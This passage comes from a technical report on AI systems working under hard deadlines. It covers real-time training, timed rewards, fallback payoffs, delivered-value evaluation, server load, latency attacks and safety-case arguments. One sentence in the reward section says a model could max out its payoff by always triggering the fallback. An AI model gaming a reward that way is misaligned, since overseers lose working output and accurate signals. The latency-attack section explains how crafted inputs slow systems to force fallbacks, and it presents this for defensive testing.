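| Game waits for the model | 0.16 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.17 / 0.02 / 0.01 |
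| Real-time practice | 0.56 / 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.56 / 0.52 |
| New observations added | 0.94 / 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.56 / 0.57 |
| Rising time pressure added | 0.94 / 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.73 / 0.60 |

A model trained on a game that paused for each decision was almost useless when the game kept moving. Practising in real time made the largest difference. New observations helped mainly at 200 tokens. Raising the time pressure gradually helped most on practised tasks at the tighter limits. But on the new task, the fully trained model's score fell from 0.89 at 200 tokens to 0.60 at 50, and the gradual schedule had added only 0.03 to the score at 50. A model trained to work quickly on familiar tasks therefore may not work as well on an unfamiliar one.

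The failures in Frogger changed at the tightest limit too. On a new task at 50 tokens per step, the model won 69.3% of games, lost 19.0% because it didn't act in time, and lost 11.7% because it made a wrong move. At 100 tokens, it had lost only 0.1% of games through wrong moves. Schneider and colleagues also trained a model that had to choose an action before every step. It was never late, but it lost 75.8% of games at 50 tokens through wrong moves, which shows that forcing an answer by the deadline can replace late answers with wrong ones.

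The gradual schedule needs a simulator, because developers can't slow down real traffic. The study also measured time in tokens and tested one small model on simple games, so it's unclear how well the method would work with a real clock or on a more complicated task.

### Rewards for finishing on time

Agents also spend time waiting for tools such as search engines, which a token limit doesn't count. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, gave models a time limit in seconds and a timer they could check. They then trained a model with this reward:

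- 0 if the answer is late
- r_f if it is on time but wrong
- r_f + r + λ × sin(πt/2T) if it is on time and right

Here t is the time taken, T is the limit, r_f is a fixed reward for a properly formatted answer delivered on time, and r is the reward for accuracy. The last term is a bonus for using the available time. A right answer at half the limit gets 71% of the bonus, and one at 95% of the limit gets 99.7%. This encourages the model to finish close to the deadline, where a small delay would make the answer worthless. Removing the bonus, or training with a limit shorter than the real one, would be safer for a hard deadline.

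Ma and colleagues tested the trained model with three quarters of the time that reasoning normally took. It finished on time in 53% of cases on competition maths, up from 30% before training. The figure rose from 36% to 52% on difficult science questions and from 48% to 56% on easier maths. Most of this improvement came from an earlier stage of training, in which the model imitated examples of timed reasoning. Even after both stages, it was late in almost half of cases, so it would still need an external cut-off and a fallback.

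Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared eleven training objectives for agents with a limit on tokens, tool calls or steps. The agents knew their total and remaining budgets at every turn. A reward of −1 whenever an agent exceeded its budget, even if it completed the task, generally kept agents within budget most often. The highest rate of success within budget most often came from a penalty that grew smoothly with the size of the overrun. A designer therefore has to decide whether it is worse for an agent to finish on time without succeeding or to need the fallback more often.

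### TORSI: learning from a slower model

A slow model can also train a fast one between tasks. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of game. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, and a faster model called Jev took about half a second. When the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.5 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.5.

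In the TORSI method, GPT-6.1-sol studies Jev's failures after the games, tries other actions in paused copies of the games, and writes instructions for Jev. Jev then tries the draft instructions in running games, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them. The system adopts new instructions only if they raise Jev's score on separate validation tasks. After two rounds, Jev scored 24.2 without help from GPT-6.1-sol during play.

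After one round, Jev scored 19.4 with both kinds of practice, but no more than 14.1 with only one or neither. TORSI doesn't change Jev's weights, so developers can use it with a model they can't retrain. However, it needs an environment that they can copy or reset, which is possible for a test version of a computer network but not for a patient.

### Adding losses and a fallback to the reward

These rewards treat all wrong answers alike, whether they miss a gas leak or cause a false alarm. A safer objective would give each kind of error its own loss and include a payoff for the fallback:

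J = Σ P_j × E[u(a_j, y)], for j from 1 to m

Here a_j is the model's output at budget b_j and y is the true situation. The payoff u is

- 0 for a right answer
- −L(a_j, y) for a wrong one, where L is the loss from that particular error
- F(y) if the model asks for the fallback or has no valid answer

F(y) is usually negative, because even a good fallback has some downside. If a designer set it to zero, the model could get the highest possible payoff by always triggering the fallback.

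The gas-leak monitor from earlier has a loss of 20 for a missed leak and 1 for a false alarm. The fallback asks an operator to check the pipe, so F is −0.2 if there is no leak and −4.2 if there is one. Suppose that after a short budget, the model can't tell 100 training cases apart, and 10 of them are leaks. The table gives the average reward for each output.

| Output | Reward for accuracy only | Reward with losses and fallback |
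|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.90 | −2.00 |
| Alarm | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Fallback | 0 | −0.60 |

Training for accuracy teaches the model to stay silent, which misses all 10 leaks. Training with losses teaches it to ask for the fallback.

Now suppose the full budget lets the model separate the cases into 90 with a 1% chance of a leak and 10 with a 91% chance. Under either reward, the model then learns to stay silent for the 90 and sound the alarm for the 10. In this example, the losses affect only the short-budget answer.

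### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested parts of this objective. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and 99% for λ = 100, the paper's example for medical diagnosis. Every wrong answer has the same penalty, however much harm it does.

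In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) assign a payoff to the fallback and stop a model as soon as the estimated value of continuing falls below that payoff. On difficult maths problems, one small model was right 16% of the time without this rule. With the rule, it answered only a tenth of the problems and got 64% of those right. Their system chose when to stop, so this wasn't a test of cut-offs imposed from outside.

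In the closest test, Chen and Li (*Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a hard limit of about 4,000 tokens. One version received a reward only for right answers, and another also received −1 for wrong ones. Unfinished answers scored zero. They also tried filtering the first version's answers after training.

| Version | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
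| Reward for right answers only | 41.4% | 18.9% | 39.7% |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 29.4% | 10.2% | 60.4% |
| Reward for right answers only, then a filter | 33.9% | 7.1% | 59.0% |

The penalty prevented 8.7 wrong answers per 100 problems, but also 12 right ones. If no answer is worth zero, the penalty is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. On a harder set of problems, it prevented 10.6 wrong answers and only 4.3 right ones.

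Chen and Li explain why a penalty can stop a model from learning. Their training method compares several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, an unfinished one scores 0 and a wrong one scores −1, so training favours running out of tokens. On average, training favours this whenever the share of submitted answers that are right is below λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of λ = 20 would put that threshold at 95%, which a model may not reach on hard problems until late in training, and by then it may have stopped attempting them.

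A reward for having no answer raises the threshold further. With a penalty of 1 and this reward set at 0.2, the threshold rises from 50% to 60%.

The filter avoids this problem because it is applied after the model has learned to solve problems. It averages the improbability of the least probable tenth of the answer's tokens, and withholds the answer if that average is too high. Chen and Li used problems with known answers to set the limit, so that the expected share of problems on which a wrong answer was submitted was at most 6.5%. This guarantee covers the average over many such tests, so a single test can exceed it, and the share in this one was 7.1%. The filter did better than the penalty on both right and wrong answers, but it too treats all wrong answers alike.

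No published work appears to have tested the full objective, with a separate loss for each kind of error, a payoff for the fallback, and cut-offs at unpredictable times. Until someone does, it is probably safer to train for accuracy at many time budgets and apply the losses afterwards, in ordinary code. Applying the losses afterwards can change which answer the system returns, but not what the model examines first. A model trained for accuracy might use a short time budget to confirm that a pressure drop has a harmless cause, whereas one trained on these losses might learn to look for a leak first.

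## Testing behaviour at the deadline

A test of a system with a hard deadline should score the action that the system carries out. A late or invalid answer therefore gets the fallback's score, however good it was. The average of these scores is the delivered value:

J(s) = E[U(A(s))]

Here s is the deadline and U is the value of an action. A(s) is the model's answer if it is valid and arrives within s, and the fallback otherwise.

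Speed and quality should be measured together, because multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer gives the wrong result if the model takes longest over the cases where its answer matters most. Suppose a system handles 100 cases. In 60 easy ones, the answer arrives on time and is worth 0.1 more than the fallback. In 40 hard ones, it arrives late and would have been worth 0.6 more. The on-time rate is 60% and the average gain across all 100 answers is 0.30, so the product is 0.18. But the system gains 0.1 in 60% of cases and nothing in the rest, so its actual average gain is only 0.06.

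To find the error in general, let t be the share of answers that arrive on time, and let v_on and v_late be the average gains of on-time and late answers. The average gain of all answers is t × v_on + (1 − t) × v_late. Multiplying this by t gives the prediction, while the delivered gain is t × v_on. The difference is

overstatement = t × (1 − t) × (v_late − v_on)

which is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 in the example. (If some answers are invalid, t is the on-time share of the valid ones, and the whole expression shrinks in proportion to the share that are valid.) The error is zero if every answer is on time or every answer is late. For a given difference in value, it is largest when half the answers arrive on time.

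### Late answers that were worth more

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) measured this error in simulated laboratory decisions. A language model reads up to five noisy measurements of an optical fibre or a batch of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles) and decides whether to accept or reject the sample. Accepting a good sample scores 1, accepting a bad one scores −1, and rejecting scores 0, minus a tiny penalty for removing the sample. If the answer is late, the system rejects the sample. The researchers set all the probabilities, so they could calculate the exact expected value of each action. This calculation would also make better decisions than any language model, so the tasks are useful only for measurement.

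Researchers compared two modes of Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model from Anthropic. The fast mode answers directly, and the thinking mode can reason first. Thinking helped a lot when time didn't matter. Over 1,200 decisions, the average loss compared with the best action was 0.268 for the fast mode and 0.057 for the thinking mode. Most of the fast mode's loss came from asking for more work when no time was left, on samples it should have accepted.

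In a second study, the model could only accept or reject. Thinking gave an advantage of 0.123 when the deadline was 60 s, but only 0.005 when it was 2.1 s, about the median time an answer with thinking took.

The model gave new answers at each deadline in that study, so the answers themselves may have changed. The main study avoided this problem by recording when each mode's answers to 1,200 new decisions arrived, with 60 s allowed, and then applying shorter deadlines to those times. The table shows the results at 2.1 s, with gains measured relative to the fallback.

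| | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on time | 96% | 45% |
| Average gain of on-time answers | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Average gain of late answers | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| On-time rate × average gain of all answers | 0.048 | 0.073 |
| Gain delivered | 0.049 | 0.023 |

Thinking mode ranks first by the product, but it delivered less than half as much as the fast mode. The model used no thinking tokens in 96% of the thinking-mode answers that arrived on time. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens gained 0.53 on average, but none arrived within 2.1 s.

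Some of the error came from mixing different kinds of decision. When the researchers compared only decisions of the same type and batch, with the same number of measurements, the prediction for thinking fell to 0.047, still twice what thinking delivered. In this comparison, the product overstated thinking's advantage over the fast mode by 0.024 (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.032). A repeat with 300 new decisions gave 0.019. The modes ranked differently in the repeat, with thinking delivering slightly more than the fast mode, though that difference could be due to chance.

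The error also depends on the fallback. The researchers rescored the same answers as if the system accepted the sample whenever an answer was late. With this fallback, the product understated thinking's advantage at deadlines of 4 and 6 s. Lateness also did much more harm. At 2.1 s, thinking delivered 0.222 less than the fast mode, compared with 0.025 less when the fallback was to reject. A team that changes its fallback therefore has to rescore its tests.

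The study did not detect these effects in Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more expensive model. Sonnet's average loss was 0.047 with thinking and 0.062 without, and thinking's advantage grew by 0.015 between the 2.1 s and 60 s deadlines, but both differences could be due to chance. The results don't rule out effects of a few hundredths. Sonnet's fast mode was already about as good as Haiku's thinking mode, so Sonnet may have had less to gain from thinking.

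The best model can depend on the deadline. On 480 decisions, chosen to include many difficult ones, Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 0.047 by 2.1 s and 0.439 by 10 s, while Sonnet's fast mode delivered 0.284 and 0.307 at the same deadlines. A system can also request a fast answer and a thinking answer together and use the thinking one if it arrives in time. On recorded answers from Haiku, this beat the better single mode by an average of 0.008 but cost 1.8 times as much as thinking alone. A live test of this method was inconclusive.

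### The effect of a busy server

Barazandeh and colleagues also tested how sharing a server affects performance under a 45 s deadline. They ran Qwen3-8B on one GPU and sent it either 8 or 56 requests at once.

| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking answers valid and on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| Average arrival of thinking answers | 39 s | 87 s |
| Fast answers valid and on time | 100% | 100% |
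| Average arrival of fast answers | 2.6 s | 14.2 s |
| Speed of each thinking answer | 35.8 tokens/s | 17.4 tokens/s |
| Total output of the server | 140 tokens/s | 438 tokens/s |

Each thinking answer took 48 s longer to arrive even though the server's total output tripled, so an engineer who looked only at total output would miss the delay. About 38 s of the delay came from slower writing, not from waiting to start.

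An answer of n tokens arrives by the deadline s only if, roughly,

n ≤ r × (s − t₀)

where t₀ is the time at which the first token appears and r is the number of tokens per second after that. With the average figures from the test, the limit fell from about 1,540 tokens to 610. At the higher load, the median thinking answer had about 1,260. Applied to the length of each answer, the formula predicts that 11% would arrive on time at the higher load, far more than the 1.4% that did, because start times and speeds varied. Engineers should therefore measure the on-time share directly and not calculate it from averages.

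These figures are for a sudden burst of requests, such as may follow an outage. In a simulation of ordinary requests from 56 laboratories using the fast mode, the GPU had spare capacity.

### A test procedure

These tests start with a single run and build up to the whole system.

1. Vary the cut-off across the whole run, from before the first answer exists until after the last one. Random cut-offs can miss brief dangerous moments. Suppose that for 0.1 ms of a 100 ms run, a program has updated a robot's speed but not its direction. A test with 1,000 random cut-offs has a 37% chance of missing that moment. Engineers should also stop the program deliberately between each pair of steps that change its output.

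2. Measure worsening for each input. Record the loss at every cut-off, then count the inputs on which it rises and note the largest rise. With a language model, it is better to cut one recorded run at several points than to start a new run for each cut-off, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. When Barazandeh and colleagues put the same 240 decisions to Haiku's fast mode twice, 23 answers changed.

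3. Count the computation after the stop signal. The measurement should run until the machine begins to act, so it includes GPU work already in the queue, any answer the model is still writing, and the final checks. The start of the clock matters too. Haiku's fast mode met the 2.1 s deadline in 98.8% of cases when the clock started as the software sent the request. In a separate run, the clock started when the measurement became available, and only 3.5% of fast answers were on time. The software had spent a median of 4.6 s preparing the requests and spacing them out.

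4. Raise the load beyond the highest level the system should ever face, both gradually and in bursts. Record the value and arrival time of each answer together. When the load falls again, measure how long the system takes to recover.

5. Delay or remove each component in turn, including the sensors, the network, the runtime monitor and the backup controller. A slow component can cause different problems from a missing one. Engineers should also make each component return invalid data, which is what defeated the bypass on AWS's support site. Components that share a server or power supply need to fail together in at least one test.

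6. Trigger many fallbacks at once, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars. The test should include whatever the fallbacks share, such as operators, phone lines or places to park, and should measure the longest wait as well as the average.

7. Check that late answers never act. Let late computations finish and deliver their answers to the machine, including one that is a millisecond late, one that arrives after a newer answer, and one that arrives after a restart. In their live test of requesting both modes, Barazandeh and colleagues let 468 late answers finish, and the system acted on none of them. Every component also needs the same rule for an answer that arrives exactly at the deadline.

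### Inputs that prolong computation

Some inputs take far longer to process than others of the same size. Such inputs can arise by accident, for example from a crowded street, or an attacker can craft them. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes an early case in which one crafted input raised the response time of a commercial translation service from about 1 ms to several seconds.

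*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that many latency attacks use an input that makes one stage of the system produce an unusually large number of items for a later stage to process, such as possible objects in an image or steps in a model's reasoning. The final answer may still be correct, so an accuracy test can miss the problem.

A slow stage doesn't always make the whole system late. Suppose the stages run one after another and normally take a total time T, of which one stage takes a share f. If that stage becomes A times slower, the system misses a deadline D only if

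A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

If a system normally takes 50 ms and one stage accounts for 5 ms of that, the stage has to become more than 11 times slower before the system misses a 100 ms deadline. In one attack on driving software, the object-tracking stage became 454 times slower on average, but the whole camera system became only 28 times slower. That was still enough to cause crashes in about 95% of simulated tests.

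The most general defence is a time limit that a clock outside the model enforces. It works even if nobody recognises the attack or knows which stage is slow. Gu and colleagues point out that a car with a safe stop as its fallback would stop rather than collide when faced with a similar delay.

An attacker who can make the system miss its deadline can trigger the fallback at will, which may itself be harmful if it takes an emergency service offline. Engineers can make this harder by limiting the number of items that enter a slow stage. Limiting the number that leave it is usually too late, because a detector that compares 19,000 candidate objects and then reports the best ten has already spent the time. One defence, which limits what enters the tracking stage and removes suspicious tracks, reduced the share of 50 ms deadlines missed under attack from 100% to 0.7%. But at its most aggressive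 setting, it cut a measure of tracking accuracy on normal video from 57 to 15.

Limits on a shared server can also shut out legitimate users. In one test, a per-user limit didn't stop an attacker with many identities. Adding an overall limit on unverified users cut the 99th-percentile response time for legitimate requests from about 1.7 s to 85 ms, but it also raised the share of legitimate unverified requests that the server rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%. Gu and colleagues found no defence that researchers had shown to work across a whole system, from the attack to its final effect. The team should therefore include the slowest inputs it can find in the test set and report how often those inputs trigger the fallback.

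### How many trials are enough

Suppose engineers cut a system off n times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With 300 trials the bound is 1%, so supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this kind of test as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would need about 47,000 trials. If the team fixes the fault, the team has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

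Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the system could fail. If the rate is per decision and the system makes ten decisions a second, it fails every 17 minutes on average. If the rate is per cut-off and there is one cut-off an hour, it fails about once a year. The bound also works for running time, so about 3,000 hours without a failure would support a rate below one failure in 1,000 hours.

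Correlated failures weaken the bound because some trials add little new information. Suppose a team records 300 traffic scenes and cuts the planner off at 100 points in each, which makes 30,000 trials. If the scene alone determines whether the planner fails, the team has only 300 independent results, and the bound is 1%, not 0.01%. Trials that share a server, a day or a sensor can also be correlated. In the load test, Barazandeh and colleagues scored 72 thinking answers at each load but ran them in 12 server sessions, so they used 12 as the sample size.

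*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offers a more cautious method, which calculates the lowest confidence an assessor should have that the failure rate is below a given limit when the tests may be correlated.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. If only 300 of the 30,000 trials took place under overload, the bound for overload is 1%. The trials use random inputs, so the bound does not apply when an attacker chooses the worst ones.

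### Using the results in a safety case

UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. UL 4600 is a standard for self-driving vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. According to its scope statement, its requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to its lists of topics. A team can therefore include its own deadline tests even if the lists don't mention them.

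ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says the ISO/PAS 8800 process begins with a safety argument and a set of requirements for the AI, before developers prepare data or train a model. The output contract belongs among those requirements. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that the AI model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while components that don't use AI fall under ISO 26262. A neural network that plans a car's path would therefore come under ISO/PAS 8800, and the clock that cuts it off would come under ISO 26262. The safety case has to cover the network, the clock and the handover between them.

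Suppose a team wants to show that a cut-off leads to an unsafe action in fewer than 1 in 10 million decisions. Testing this directly would take about 30 million trials. The team can instead divide the claim into two parts:

- At most 1 in 1,000 decisions reaches a cut-off. The evidence is 3,000 independent decisions at peak load, all of which finished in time.
- At most 1 in 10,000 cut-offs leads to an unsafe action. The evidence is 30,000 independent forced cut-offs without a failure.

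Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10 million. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the team can be at least 90% confident that both hold. But the second rate applies only if the forced cut-offs resemble real ones. It doesn't apply if the team forced them on an idle machine and real ones happen when the machine is overloaded and the fallback is slow too.

The team also has to justify the target of 1 in 10 million. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over.

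The UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to make a safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A simulator that pauses while the planner computes can't provide evidence of how the planner behaves at a deadline, however realistic it is otherwise.

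The rules also require monitoring after release. Manufacturers can use it to log every cut-off, the action that followed and how long the fallback lasted, then compare the rates with those in the safety case. If 1 in 200 decisions reaches a cut-off on real roads, instead of 1 in 1,000, the bound on unsafe actions rises to 1 in 2 million, even if no fallback has failed yet.
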